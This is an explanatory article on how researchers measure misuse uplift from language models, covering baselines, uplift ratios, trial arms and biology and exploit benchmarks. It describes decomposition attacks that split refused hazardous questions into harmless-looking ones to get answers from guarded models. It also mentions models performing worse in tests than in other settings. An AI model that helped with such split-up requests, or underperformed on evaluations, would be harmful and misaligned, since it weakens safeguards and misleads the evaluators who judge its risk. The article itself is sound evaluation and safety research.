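# Measuring misuse uplift by whether people and AI agents complete real subtasks

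## What misuse uplift is and how it is measured

Misuse uplift is how much more successful a person or an AI agent is at a harmful task when using a model than when using only other available means. The models are large language models, which are programs that learn from text, answer questions and write code. When they run as agents, they also carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Among harmful tasks, governments and developers are most concerned about attacks on computer systems and the making of biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report surveys the evidence, and more than 30 countries and international organisations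 nominated advisers for it.

Organisations define "uplift" differently. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful uplift much as above, as a user's marginal gain in the ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already enable. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares other usages. The research institute RAND has used the word more broadly, for any gain in human performance from AI access, and OpenAI has used it for differences between one version of a model and the next. The word also implies a gain, but some studies find that AI access leaves people no better at a task. For that reason, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call "human uplift study" a misnomer.

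### A failed cake

A home baker's sponge cake sinks in the middle every time. The baker has the recipe, a kitchen, a shelf of cookbooks and a search engine, but after a week still cannot find the fault. The baker then asks a language model five ordinary questions: what baking powder does, how long an opened tin of it stays active, at what temperature a sponge sets, how to check whether an oven runs cool, and how the depth of a cake tin changes the baking time. None of the answers mentions this cake, but together they point to a cool oven and a tin too deep for the recipe's baking time, and the next cake comes out level.

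The baker is the solver, the person or agent who attempts the step. Repairing the recipe is a subtask, which is one concrete step of a longer task (such as catering a wedding) and has its own test of success. Here the test might be whether the cake is still level an hour after it leaves the oven. Leakage is what the answers together add to the solver's background knowledge, though in misuse testing the word refers only to hazardous information. A pastry chef would have learned nothing from the same five answers, so leakage depends on the reader as well as the text.

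Leakage can occur without uplift. If the baker could have found the fault in a cookbook within ten minutes, the model's answers still provided new information but added almost nothing to the baker's chance of success. Measuring uplift requires a baseline, which is the solver's chance of success with existing knowledge and ordinary tools but without the model's information. A single repaired cake doesn't provide one, since the next attempt might have worked anyway. Suppose six of twenty bakers succeed with cookbooks and a search engine, while thirteen of another twenty succeed when they also get the five answers. The difference is evidence of uplift. Several formulas can express it as a number, but with only forty bakers, any of them would give a result with a wide margin of error.

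### Why one answer settles little

Many safety tests judge one answer at a time, recording whether the model refuses a harmful question or how harmful its reply is. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) argued in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that such tests miss what a reader can assemble from several acceptable replies. They chose multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and chemistry that a safety filter flagged as unsafe when asked outright. An AI system split each question into harmless-looking ones and put them to another model. After it had collected the replies, its confidence in the right answers rose on average. Each set of questions and replies typically ran to six exchanges, and the same filter raised only 0.03 to 0.34 flags per set, depending on the system and the subject, so a tester who judged the exchanges one by one would have passed nearly all of them.

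Scoring each answer and adding up the scores does not fix the problem, because answers depend on one another. The temperature at which a sponge sets is of little use to a baker until another answer explains how to tell that the oven runs cool. Glukhov and colleagues derive an upper bound on the leakage from a set of answers, which is the sum of the bounds for each answer plus a term for the dependence between the answers. They compare the problem to one in privacy research, where deleting names from a dataset failed to keep people anonymous because a combination of the remaining details could still identify someone.

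Judging single answers can also exaggerate the danger. A reply may look alarming but add nothing because the solver already knew it, any search engine offers it, or it is wrong. Red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, tends to stop once the output appears. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that this does not show whether anyone could act on the output, and that red-team reports rarely compare the result with what motivated people manage using conventional tools. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, make the same complaint about tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse. They argue that a tester who knows a model can produce harmful output must still specify who the solver is, what that person could find out anyway, which attack is in scope,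 how to score the result, and how large an effect counts as material.

### Four ways to read leakage

Given a set of answers, a tester can measure what it is worth to a solver in four ways. In rough order of cost, from the cheapest:

- For a change in likelihood, the tester observes how much probability a model in the solver's role gives to the right answer before and after it reads the set.
- For a change in multiple-choice score, the tester observes how many more questions the solver gets right after reading the set.
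- For a judge's rating, the tester observes what grade a person or a model gives to an answer or a plan after reading it, without carrying it out.
- For a change in task success, the tester observes how much more often solvers complete the subtask with the information than without it.

Likelihoods, multiple-choice scores and ratings are proxy scores, which are easier to measure than task success and stand in for it. Likelihood picks up the smallest changes. If a solver's belief in the right option rises from 10 to 40 per cent while a wrong option stays at 45, the likelihood has quadrupled, but the solver still picks the wrong option and the multiple-choice score does not change. Glukhov and colleagues chose a likelihood-based measure over accuracy partly for this reason. Both measurements, however, need a prewritten question with the right answer among the options, and the baker had no such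 list of possible faults to choose from.

Ratings can cover free text and whole plans. In the study that Gupta and colleagues ran for Amazon, people with little scientific training drew up attack plans, some with a model's help and some with web search alone. Experts who did not know which group had written each plan rated its accuracy and completeness on eleven-point scales and estimated its probability of success. This kind of rating is often called rubric scoring because the judge follows a fixed list of items. The experts judged the instructions in some model-assisted plans to be as good as those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. Yet the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological plans, so expert-level text is evidently not enough to show a gain over web search alone. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the probabilities of success remained the experts' guesses.

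How much this matters depends on how hard it is to turn a good plan into a finished result. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that this is hard in biology because untrained people more often lack skill than knowledge. They reserve "real uplift" for gains in what someone can do at the bench, and treat better answers or plans as knowledge-based uplift.

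### In what sense task success is ground truth

In machine learning, ground truth is the outcome used to check an easier measurement. Task success can serve as ground truth for the three proxy scores because it reflects everything that happens between the text and the result. Misreadings and wasted days reduce the solver's chance of success, as they would a real attacker's, and an instrument or a program can check the result without relying on anyone's opinion of the text. But a success rate is specific to a particular solver, step and set of conditions, and it can change when any of them does.

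The largest public laboratory trial so far shows that measured uplift can depend on which step is tested. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks that together model a virology workflow open to misuse. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025. The core sequence of three tasks was completed by 5.2 per cent of the model group and 6.6 per cent of the internet group. Among the same participants, 68.8 per cent of the model group and 55.3 per cent of the internet group completed one task within that sequence, keeping cells alive through three successive transfers, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

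Uplift also depends on who is doing the task. Hong and colleagues suggest that a trained biologist can spot a wrong reply and knows what to ask next, while a novice may be unable to do either. If so, a model's answers could be much more useful to one than to the other, and we could infer little about experts from a result for novices.

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a three-day laboratory task with ten volunteers. On the first attempt, three of the five volunteers with a model finished, compared with one of the five without. A second attempt raised the count in both groups. Staff also gave hints to volunteers who got stuck, so the researchers warn against taking the success of the people without a model as ground truth. Researchers also choose the pass mark. Hong and colleagues lowered theirs for virus production after their trial had ended, but before they knew which results belonged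 to which group.

Treaties, national security law and the danger of publishing the results keep researchers from testing actual weapons work, so they often test harmless procedures that resemble it, as Bengio and colleagues explain. This raises the question of construct validity, which is whether success at the stand-in task reflects the real capability or only a narrow substitute that is easy to score. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that before anyone extends results from a stand-in task to a harmful one, the stand-in should be shown to predict performance on other, similar tasks, for instance by explaining more than a quarter of the variation in cases outside the data used to fit the prediction. That threshold is modest, since almost three quarters of the variation can go unexplained, and the final step from safe tasks to harmful ones remains untested by design.

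Hong and colleagues list gaps of this kind in their trial. They supplied the materials and a working laboratory, which a real attacker would have to obtain. They also split the workflow into separate tasks and simplified some of them, so passing all five would not show that a participant could run such a project alone.

### What benchmarks predict

Task success is expensive to measure, and most of what developers publish about dangerous capabilities comes from benchmarks, which are standardised sets of questions or tasks with fixed scoring. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. One reason is that many benchmarks do not measure the capability they name. For example, a model can use shortcuts to pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question, which inflates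 its score. Another reason is that models with similar scores can behave differently. In one experiment they cite, models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable counterparts.

That experiment had nothing to do with weapons, but another comparison comes closer. Bengio and colleagues also report that OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94 per cent of domain experts on a test of troubleshooting virology protocols. In the study by Hong and colleagues, novices who could use o3 and several other leading models completed the core sequence no more often than the internet group, who had no models. This doesn't rule out that the models helped, because so few people in either group finished that the result is compatible with anything from a quarter of the internet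 group's success rate to about 2.6 times that rate. When the researchers pooled all five tasks afterwards, their best estimate was a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, again with a range that includes no gain. It does seem safe to conclude that access to a model that outscored nearly all experts was not enough to make novices able to do the work.

Benchmarks may also understate the risk. Models sometimes perform worse in tests than in other settings, and Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether current biological and chemical evaluations overstate or understate the risk. Half a year later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still counted it among the field's persistent difficulties that benchmark and audit results translate poorly to real-world settings, and to worst-case risks in particular.

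The sceptical claim is about benchmark performance taken alone. An easily obtained score, or a combination of several, might still forecast task success well once calibrated against real outcomes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting a regression of the uplift measured in earlier trials on the benchmark scores of the models tested, then using it to estimate a new model's uplift from its scores. They would keep human trials for spot checks and alarming forecasts. The regression would need a set of comparable trials across several models, and the companies' existing studies differ too much in their tasks and scoring to provide one.

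## Comparing success with and without the information

The simplest measure of misuse uplift is a subtraction, in which P stands for the share of solvers who complete the subtask:

uplift difference = P(success with the information) − P(success at baseline)

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to divide. Their uplift ratio is

U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people alone)

so a value of 1 means no gain, and a value of 5 means that people do five times as well with the model. They argue that readers without technical training can grasp a ratio easily. Because it has no unit, it also allows comparisons between studies that measure different things, such as accuracy and speed. They extend this to ratings on a subjective scale, where the argument is weaker. A plan that a judge rates 8 out of 10 isn't twice as good as a plan that gets a 4 in any sense a tester could check, since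 the scale has no natural zero. Success rates do have one.

The ratio and the difference between success rates can give very different impressions of the same results. Suppose a model's answers raise success from 1 to 5 per cent on one subtask and from 10 to 50 per cent on another. Both gains are fivefold, but the first is 4 percentage points and the second is 40. Forecasting how many more attempts would succeed therefore requires the difference. The ratio is more useful for estimating the effect on solvers with a lower baseline, but only if the model multiplies everyone's chances by about the same factor, an assumption that needs testing.

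The choice between a ratio and a difference also affects which results count as alarming. Vaccaro and colleagues offer U ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect of safety concern. A subtask that more than a fifth of solvers complete unaided cannot reach that threshold, because five times its success rate would exceed 100 per cent. Gupta and colleagues used a difference instead, requiring a gain that was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the metric's range, or ten points on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. A rise from 1 to 5 per cent is fivefold but only four points, so it meets the first threshold and misses the second, while a rise from 40 to 80 per cent meets only the second.

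Some studies report a third number, the odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Its headline result, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, which is a ratio of roughly 3.5 and a difference of about 12 points. The gap between the two kinds of ratio widens as success becomes more common. For the rise from 10 to 50 per cent, the odds ratio is 9, while the ratio of success rates is 5. If a study gives both success rates, readers can calculate all three measures.

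### When nobody succeeds at baseline

The success rate with the model can't be divided by the baseline when the baseline is zero. If nobody can do the task alone but some people can do it with the model, Vaccaro and colleagues treat U as infinite and read this as a "novel-capability flag". In their view, the model has then turned someone who posed no threat into someone who does, and it deserves the highest level of scrutiny.

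A test can show only that nobody in a sample succeeded. If none of twenty solvers completes a subtask, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent (the upper 95 per cent confidence limit). If one of another twenty then succeeds with the model's answers, U is infinite because of one person, who may have been lucky or unusually able. The success rates differ by 5 percentage points, which could easily happen by chance if the answers had no effect.

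The flag seems most convincing when the tester has some reason besides the count to think the baseline is really zero, for instance if the subtask depends on a fact that the solver cannot find anywhere else. Without such a reason, the tester can still estimate a rough minimum for the ratio. If twelve of twenty succeed with the answers and none of twenty succeed without them, the success rates are 60 per cent and at most 14 per cent. That is at least a fourfold gain, or somewhat less after allowing for chance in the first group too.

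The result is harder to interpret when no solver in either group completes the subtask. The information may have been useless, or the subtask may have been too hard for these solvers whatever they read. Comparing these two groups alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

### The arms of the comparison

Each group in such a comparison is called an arm, and each additional arm can rule out another explanation of the result. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three. In the first, people work without the AI but keep search engines, documentation and whatever else they would normally use, because taking those away would make the AI look more helpful than it is. In the second, the AI attempts the task alone. In the third, people work with the AI through the interface they would have in practice.

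The AI-alone arm is needed because if a person only pastes in the question and hands over the reply, the test measures only the model. To measure what the person adds, Vaccaro and colleagues define a synergy ratio, which divides the performance of people with AI by the better of people alone and AI alone. Zhang and colleagues ran all three arms, and on many of their tasks the models alone did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 0.253 and the best model alone scored 0.492, for a synergy ratio of about 0.5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, novices with models did better, scoring 0.278 against 0.211 for the best model alone. An assisted novice's score is therefore a poor guide to the best result anyone could get from the same model. The AI-alone arm is limited in a physical laboratory, where a model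 with no equipment to control can write a plan but can't carry it out.

In these designs, people chat freely with a model. A test of leakage can instead give every solver the same fixed set of answers. The result then doesn't depend on the solver's skill at asking questions, but solvers can't ask follow-up questions. This approach also allows two further arms. Neither is part of Vaccaro and colleagues' design, and the case for them is an inference from ordinary experimental practice.

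One control is an irrelevant text of the same length. Some of the apparent uplift might come from receiving any text at all, because reading takes time and may encourage people to keep trying, and a longer prompt can change how an AI agent behaves. Zhang and colleagues write that no placebo exists for access to a language model. Their participants knew which group they were in, and the researchers acknowledge that expectations may have biased the results.

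A close substitute exists in another field. *The As-If Machine* (2026), which tested whether personalised AI-written scenarios make distant policy risks feel closer, included an "interactive placebo" in which people used the same AI writing tool on an unrelated topic. A placebo for a fixed text is even easier to make. The irrelevant text should probably stay close to the subject, though, because bakers with a sunken sponge who receive five answers about sourdough will guess that they are in the control group. Five accurate answers about sponge cakes that have nothing to do with ovens or tins would be better.

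The other is a reference answer, a solution that an expert has already checked. The success rate with it sets a ceiling on how much information could help. If 10 per cent of solvers succeed at baseline, 25 per cent with the model's answers and 40 per cent with the reference, the model supplied half of the gain that information could provide. If only 12 per cent succeed with the reference, the solvers lack skill, time or equipment, and we can learn very little about the content of the model's answers from a null result. A correct solution to a harmful subtask is hazardous, so this arm is best suited to stand-in tasks.

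| Arm | What the solver has | Explanation it helps to exclude | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools | Existing knowledge, search engine, documentation | The solver would have succeeded anyway | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| With the information | The same tools plus the model's answers | The answers look dangerous but are no use in practice | Vaccaro and colleagues, for live access to a model; the fixed set of answers is an inference |
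| AI alone | No solver; the model that gave the answers attempts the subtask | The solver merely passed on finished work | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Irrelevant text | The same tools plus a useless text of equal length | Any text would have helped | Inference, with *The As-If Machine* as the nearest precedent |
| Reference answer | The same tools plus a checked solution | No information could have helped these solvers | Inference |

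Subtasks that involve repairing something need a control group that attempts the repair without the model. Gupta and colleagues distinguished generative uplift, where the model helps someone make a plan from scratch, from revisionist uplift, where it helps improve an existing plan. They measured generative uplift by comparing the model group with the search-only group. To measure revisionist uplift, they had a group that planned without the model on the first day revise with it on the second. In at least one domain, the two measures showed significant effects in opposite directions, so a test of one kind of uplift can't replace a test of the other. But nobody in the study revised a plan without the model, so the revisionist figure includes any improvement that a second day of work would have produced anyway. A group that revised with search alone would have made it possible to separate the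 two effects.

### What belongs in the baseline

The same answers can produce a large uplift or none, depending on what the comparison group has. Web search used to clearly separate people without AI help from people with it, but search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so people with "only the internet" may be reading a language model's output without asking for it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) discuss this problem, along with baselines that correspond to the online resources of 2023, in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations.

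Zhang and colleagues had their control group use a plain-results tab to avoid the summaries. They logged all use of models on their own platform, though they could not exclude use elsewhere. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the devices and the network, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasionally using AI tools.

The documents that a tester supplies can also affect the comparison. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models outscored those without on seven of the eight task sets. On the eighth, a long virology problem, both groups received the published paper that described the underlying method. The group without models scored 0.582 and the group with them scored 0.534, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers suspect that the models had little to add because participants could read the paper instead of searching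 the literature. That is plausible, but the researchers also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, which could also explain the result.

Measured uplift also depends on the solver's skill. In Gupta and colleagues' study of novices, participants in the chemical scenario needed at least one completed college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, but could not have finished a major or minor in the field or have equivalent experience. The nuclear scenario had no minimum requirement. Requiring more training would raise the baseline and leave less room for uplift, though trained people may also make better use of the answers.

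An attacker may already be able to use an open-weight model, since anyone can download and run its trained parameters, so testers have to decide whether to give the control group one too. They can limit the control group to search without AI if they want to measure how much language models as a whole have changed what people can do. If they want to measure what releasing one more model would add, which is closer to the decision a developer faces, they can give the control group the best open-weight model.

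The drawback of the second baseline, however, is that it changes over time. Suppose five successive releases each raise success on a subtask by 4 points, from 10 to 30 per cent. None would reach a ten-point threshold when compared with its predecessor, yet together they triple the success rate. It therefore seems wise to keep one baseline fixed, such as the web without AI, and also compare against a current one. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists shifting baselines among the recurring difficulties they found.

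### Finding tasks that leave room for a gain

A comparison can also fail because the tasks are too easy. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025, revised 2026) argues that people can solve most existing safety tests with web searches and open-weight models that lack safeguards. On such tests, uplift is close to zero however much a stronger model knows. Refusals are also rare. Two of Anthropic's Claude models answered more than 99.9 per cent of the questions on a leading misuse benchmark, so it couldn't be used to test whether safeguards block anything.

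In their set-up, the solver is a weak model that will answer harmful questions, and the information comes from a strong model that refuses them when someone asks outright. The attacker obtains the strong model's help through requests that look harmless. Their measure is a difference:

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

Here T is a set of tasks, r_weak is the share that the weak model gets right alone, and r_attack is the share the attacker gets right with the strong model's help. For a task to be usable, it has to meet three conditions:

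- The weak model cannot do it, and scores no better than random guessing.
- The guarded strong model refuses it.
- A strong model without restrictions can answer it, which shows that the task is feasible.

The third condition does some of the work of a reference-answer arm, because it removes items that no available information would solve.

Very few items meet all three. Brown and colleagues had a model rewrite questions from an existing benchmark into more harmful ones, which gave them 4,800 candidates. They kept the 4,042 on which several strong models agreed on the answer, and then the 1,227 of those that a guarded model refused. At the end, 50 biology questions remained, about 1 per cent of the candidates. (An appendix describes three rounds totalling 7,500 candidates, which would make it less than 1 per cent.) They also produced 15 cybersecurity questions.

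The steepest loss came in the last step, which removed questions that weak models could often answer correctly. Some of those correct answers must have been lucky guesses, but the loss still suggests that many refusals withheld answers an attacker could have got from a weaker model.

There is a trap in choosing items this way. If a tester keeps only the questions that a weak model got wrong, some will be questions it was merely unlucky on, and its score in those same runs will understate what it can do. The baseline should come from fresh runs. The items are also hard only for the models that served as filters. When Brown and colleagues gave the same 50 questions to larger open-weight models, with and without answers from OpenAI's GPT-5, the uplift ranged from large to nil:

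| Open-weight solver | Correct alone | Correct with GPT-5's answers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 34% | 71% | 37 points | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 10 points | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 0 points | 1.0 |

Part of the 37 points in the top row reflects fewer refusals rather than new knowledge. Brown and colleagues note that Llama scored low by itself partly because it refused some questions, and that modest additional training can remove an open-weight model's refusals. An attacker who did that would start from a higher baseline.

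The zero gain in the bottom row isn't reassuring either, because that solver already got 73 per cent right without help and so had most of what the test measures. Its baseline may be high partly because a Qwen3 model was among those whose agreement decided which answers counted as correct. The zero is also specific to GPT-5, since the same solver gained 12 points with answers from Google's Gemini 2.5.

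Each "task" behind Brown and colleagues' misuse rate is a multiple-choice question, and success means picking the option that the strong models had agreed on. Ten models ranked in nearly the same order on the new questions as on hard biology benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.94). This is good evidence that the questions are difficult in the intended way, but not that a solver who gets them right could carry out any of the steps they describe. The difference measure and the three conditions would apply just as well to subtasks with a practical test of success, but the 1 per cent survival rate suggests that suitable ones would be hard to find.

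### Uplift for whom?

One could object that uplift isn't a property of the model at all, because the same answers added 37 points for one solver and nothing for another. On this view, asking how much uplift a model provides makes sense only if the question specifies the solver. Results from human studies also vary. Vaccaro and colleagues list the values of U that published studies imply. For drafting plans to acquire biological weapons, the report that accompanied Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet implies a value of 2.1, while a later Anthropic study that included the same model implies 1.5 for it.

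Measured uplift depends on who takes part and what the comparison group has, but it is still meaningful. The effect of a drug depends on the same two things, and medical researchers deal with this by stating both. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a similar template for AI studies. Under it, a claim should specify the population and task, the kind of AI access, the outcome, the size of the effect with its uncertainty, the alternative available to the comparison group, and the period of the study. It should also say that conclusions beyond that scope need more evidence.

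For the bakers with the sunken cakes, the reported result would read roughly like this: "Among home bakers with a recipe and a working kitchen, adding five model answers to cookbooks and a search engine raised the share who baked a level cake within a week from 30 to 65 per cent, a gain of 35 points (95 per cent confidence interval about 6 to 64)." This result does not measure how much the answers would help pastry chefs.

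This reply has a drawback, because a developer with a table of uplifts for different solvers still has to make one decision about release. Someone has to judge which solver most resembles the attackers of concern. Romero-Severson and colleagues expect most laboratory studies to recruit college students, who tend to be motivated and familiar with AI, and they consider this a hard limit on what such studies can contribute to an ongoing assessment of risk. They recommend recording as much about each participant as research ethics rules allow, which at least lets readers see how much the participants differ from those attackers.

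Evaluators also need to choose solvers and baselines before they see the results. In Brown and colleagues' figures, the answers gave Qwen3 no uplift but doubled Llama's success rate, so a developer could truthfully report only the first result and a critic only the second.

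## Choosing the steps and defining success

A comparison between arms can detect a gain only on the step that the solvers attempt, so testers have to choose that step carefully. It should have four properties:

- It stops most solvers at baseline, which leaves room for a gain.
- Missing information, rather than a lack of skill or equipment, is a large part of what stops them.
- Testers can run it safely, because the step is harmless or because it takes place on isolated computers.
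- Someone else can check the outcome without relying on the solver's account.

Choosing a wedding menu would be a poor test because anyone can do it. Piping icing would also be a poor test because it takes a steady hand, which a novice can't get from reading. Repairing the sunken sponge would be a good test because it has all four properties.

The simplest way to find a step that stops people is to watch where they stop. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) did this with AI agents writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in software to do something its security should prevent. They divided the work into 16 stages. Publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and triggered a crash, but hardly ever took control of the program. An uplift test would have had little room to show a gain at the crash stage but plenty at the later ones. Such findings go out of date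 quickly. *ExploitBench* came out in May 2026, and by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 per cent on it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

To find out whether a lack of information is the obstacle, testers can give some solvers a checked reference answer, as described above. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) lets testers do this in finer detail. They can separately include or withhold a description of the flaw, an input that triggers it, and the patch that later fixed it, then compare success rates to see how much each piece helps.

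### Repairing a protocol

In a troubleshooting task, the solver reads about a laboratory protocol (a written procedure for an experiment) that isn't working well and has to find a change that fixes it. To do that, the solver must first understand the evidence. BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks that OpenAI released in November 2026, tests this skill. In *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, OpenAI explains that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Benchmarks that use charts and images selected for scientific papers may miss this, so BioBasicsBench uses raw experimental data.

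Scoring an actual repair requires an answer key, and real laboratory records can provide one. For *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar (2026) compared published protocols with the versions scientists had modified during their own experiments, and turned the differences into 149 tasks. A weighted rubric awards points for each element of a correct change. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2 per cent, and the other eight models scored between 34.1 and 47.1 per cent.

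Such a key records what one laboratory did, so a solver who proposes a different change that might have worked just as well will lose points. *K-Bench* (2026) tests agents on requests that scientists really made, and describes this as giving up a clean reference key in return for fidelity to real work. Benchling, the software company that published BenchBench-Protocol, had several experts review the changes, but its president says the company still took time to learn how to separate idiosyncratic decisions from sound reasoning (Singhal, in *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*). An answer can also earn points and still fail in practice. Singhal reports that models often give answers that seem sensible on paper but overlook how experiments behave.

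In September 2026, Gamow Labs, a company that produces biological data for AI, released a related test called *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026). It uses 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. An agent receives the records that existed at the time and has to commit to the next step. Graders apply 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria drawn from what the laboratory decided. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each passed about 41 per cent of the criteria, which doesn't mean they got 41 per cent of the decisions right. The agents passed 47 per cent of the criteria about identifying what something was, but only 21 per cent of those about choosing or ranking. No agent passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

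Reilly and colleagues then selected five central decisions that every agent had got wrong, added one sentence to each task and ran GPT-6 Astra again. Each sentence pointed to evidence the agent already had, without stating the answer. The agent made all five decisions correctly. If the result holds up, a failure at baseline does not necessarily mean that the solver lacks the facts, and an answer with no hazardous facts could still produce uplift by directing the solver to evidence it already has.

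The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. Reilly and colleagues ran each hinted task once, and they don't report a second run without the hint or with an irrelevant sentence instead. Some decisions might have changed on another try even without a hint, though it would be surprising if all five changed by chance. One hint was "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander." Four of the five agents had already designed the right experiment for that task and ranked it second, so the hint came close to telling them how to choose.

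Repeating the repaired protocol in the lab avoids the problems of a written key. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) describes a test of this kind by OpenAI and the biosecurity startup Red Queen Bio. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that the efficiency of a harmless protocol for copying DNA rose 79-fold after GPT-5 suggested changes to it. The gain was measured, so it didn't depend on how convincing the suggestions looked, but it isn't a measure of uplift without a baseline.

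Even in a bench test, a good repair can fail because of clumsy handling, and a useless one can appear to work because the original protocol sometimes succeeds by chance. Testers can make both errors less likely by running the repaired and unrepaired protocols side by side several times, with staff who don't know which is which.

### Judging a plan

Nobody can carry out an attack plan to see whether it works, so success has to be defined by the judgement of experts who read and score the plan. They can score completeness, meaning how many of the necessary stages the plan covers, and check for fatal errors, which would make the whole plan fail however good the rest was.

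Scoring should treat completeness and fatal errors separately. A wedding caterer's plan that gets nineteen of twenty items right would score 95 per cent, but it would still fail if the one mistake left the ovens without electricity. A better rule would count a plan as successful only if it reaches a fixed level of completeness and contains no fatal error. The experts would have to agree beforehand on which errors are fatal, which may be difficult because a capable attacker might notice a mistake and correct it along the way.

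OpenAI used a much looser endpoint for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a passage quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). The company asked two experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for biological threats from the model using simple, open-ended prompts. Overall, they judged that the model was weak at this and struggled to combine known concepts creatively. OpenAI reasonably withheld the specific findings because publishing them could be dangerous, but readers can't tell what the model would have had to produce for the experts to reach a different verdict. A developer could publish the scoring rule and how often the experts agreed without revealing any of the ideas.

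### Running an exploit

Exploits are easier to check because a computer can run them. The tester installs software with a known flaw on an isolated system and hides a secret that only a successful attack can reach. In ExploitGym, the secret is a newly generated string called a flag, which the solver has to submit. Wang and colleagues built the benchmark's 898 tasks from real flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel, and V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript.

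Lee and Brumley's benchmark covers 41 flaws in V8 and has an automatic check for each of the 16 stages. The grading program runs the solver's submission on untouched copies of the software, with new random values each time, so a solver can't pass by altering the test system or printing an answer from an earlier run. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes a similar check for attacks on networks. It uses markers in separate places for ordinary and administrator access, so a solver who gains only ordinary access gets no credit for administrator access.

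A crash is a poor substitute for these checks because it shows only that the solver triggered the flaw. The newsletter CyberMaterial reports OpenAI's figures for two versions of a security model. The newer version reproduced 85.6 per cent of known flaws on one benchmark, up from 81.8 per cent. On ExploitGym, where the model had to produce a working exploit, the score rose from 25.95 to 39.5 per cent, so measuring only the reproduction of flaws would have missed most of the improvement.

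OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra gives these scores, for which the company ran its own models without production safeguards:

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% | 70% |
| ExploitBench with flaws from June to August 2026 | 39.0% | 5.5% | not given |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.3% | 22.0% |

OpenAI built the version with recent flaws because models may have encountered the older ones in training. Astra's drop from 100 to 39 per cent is consistent with this, although the recent flaws may also be harder to exploit.

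Even an automatic check can mislead when the solver reaches the goal by another route. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted as successes, because in the other 90 cases it had used a different flaw from the one in the task. An AI judge identified which flaw had been used, and Lee and Brumley criticise the benchmark for relying on one. Their criticism seems overstated, since the judge decides only this and the flag check is automatic. On 58 cases that human reviewers had also labelled, one judge matched the human labels every time and another matched them on 56.

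The right count depends on the purpose of the test. An attacker doesn't care which flaw gives them access, so the count of flags (210) is a closer measure of harm. The stricter count (120) is better for measuring the value of information about one particular flaw.

What success means also depends on whether the test system's defences are on. Wang and colleagues switched off standard defences for their main results. When they reran the successful tasks with the defences on, Claude Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's fell from 120 to 21. Lee and Brumley left the defences on throughout.

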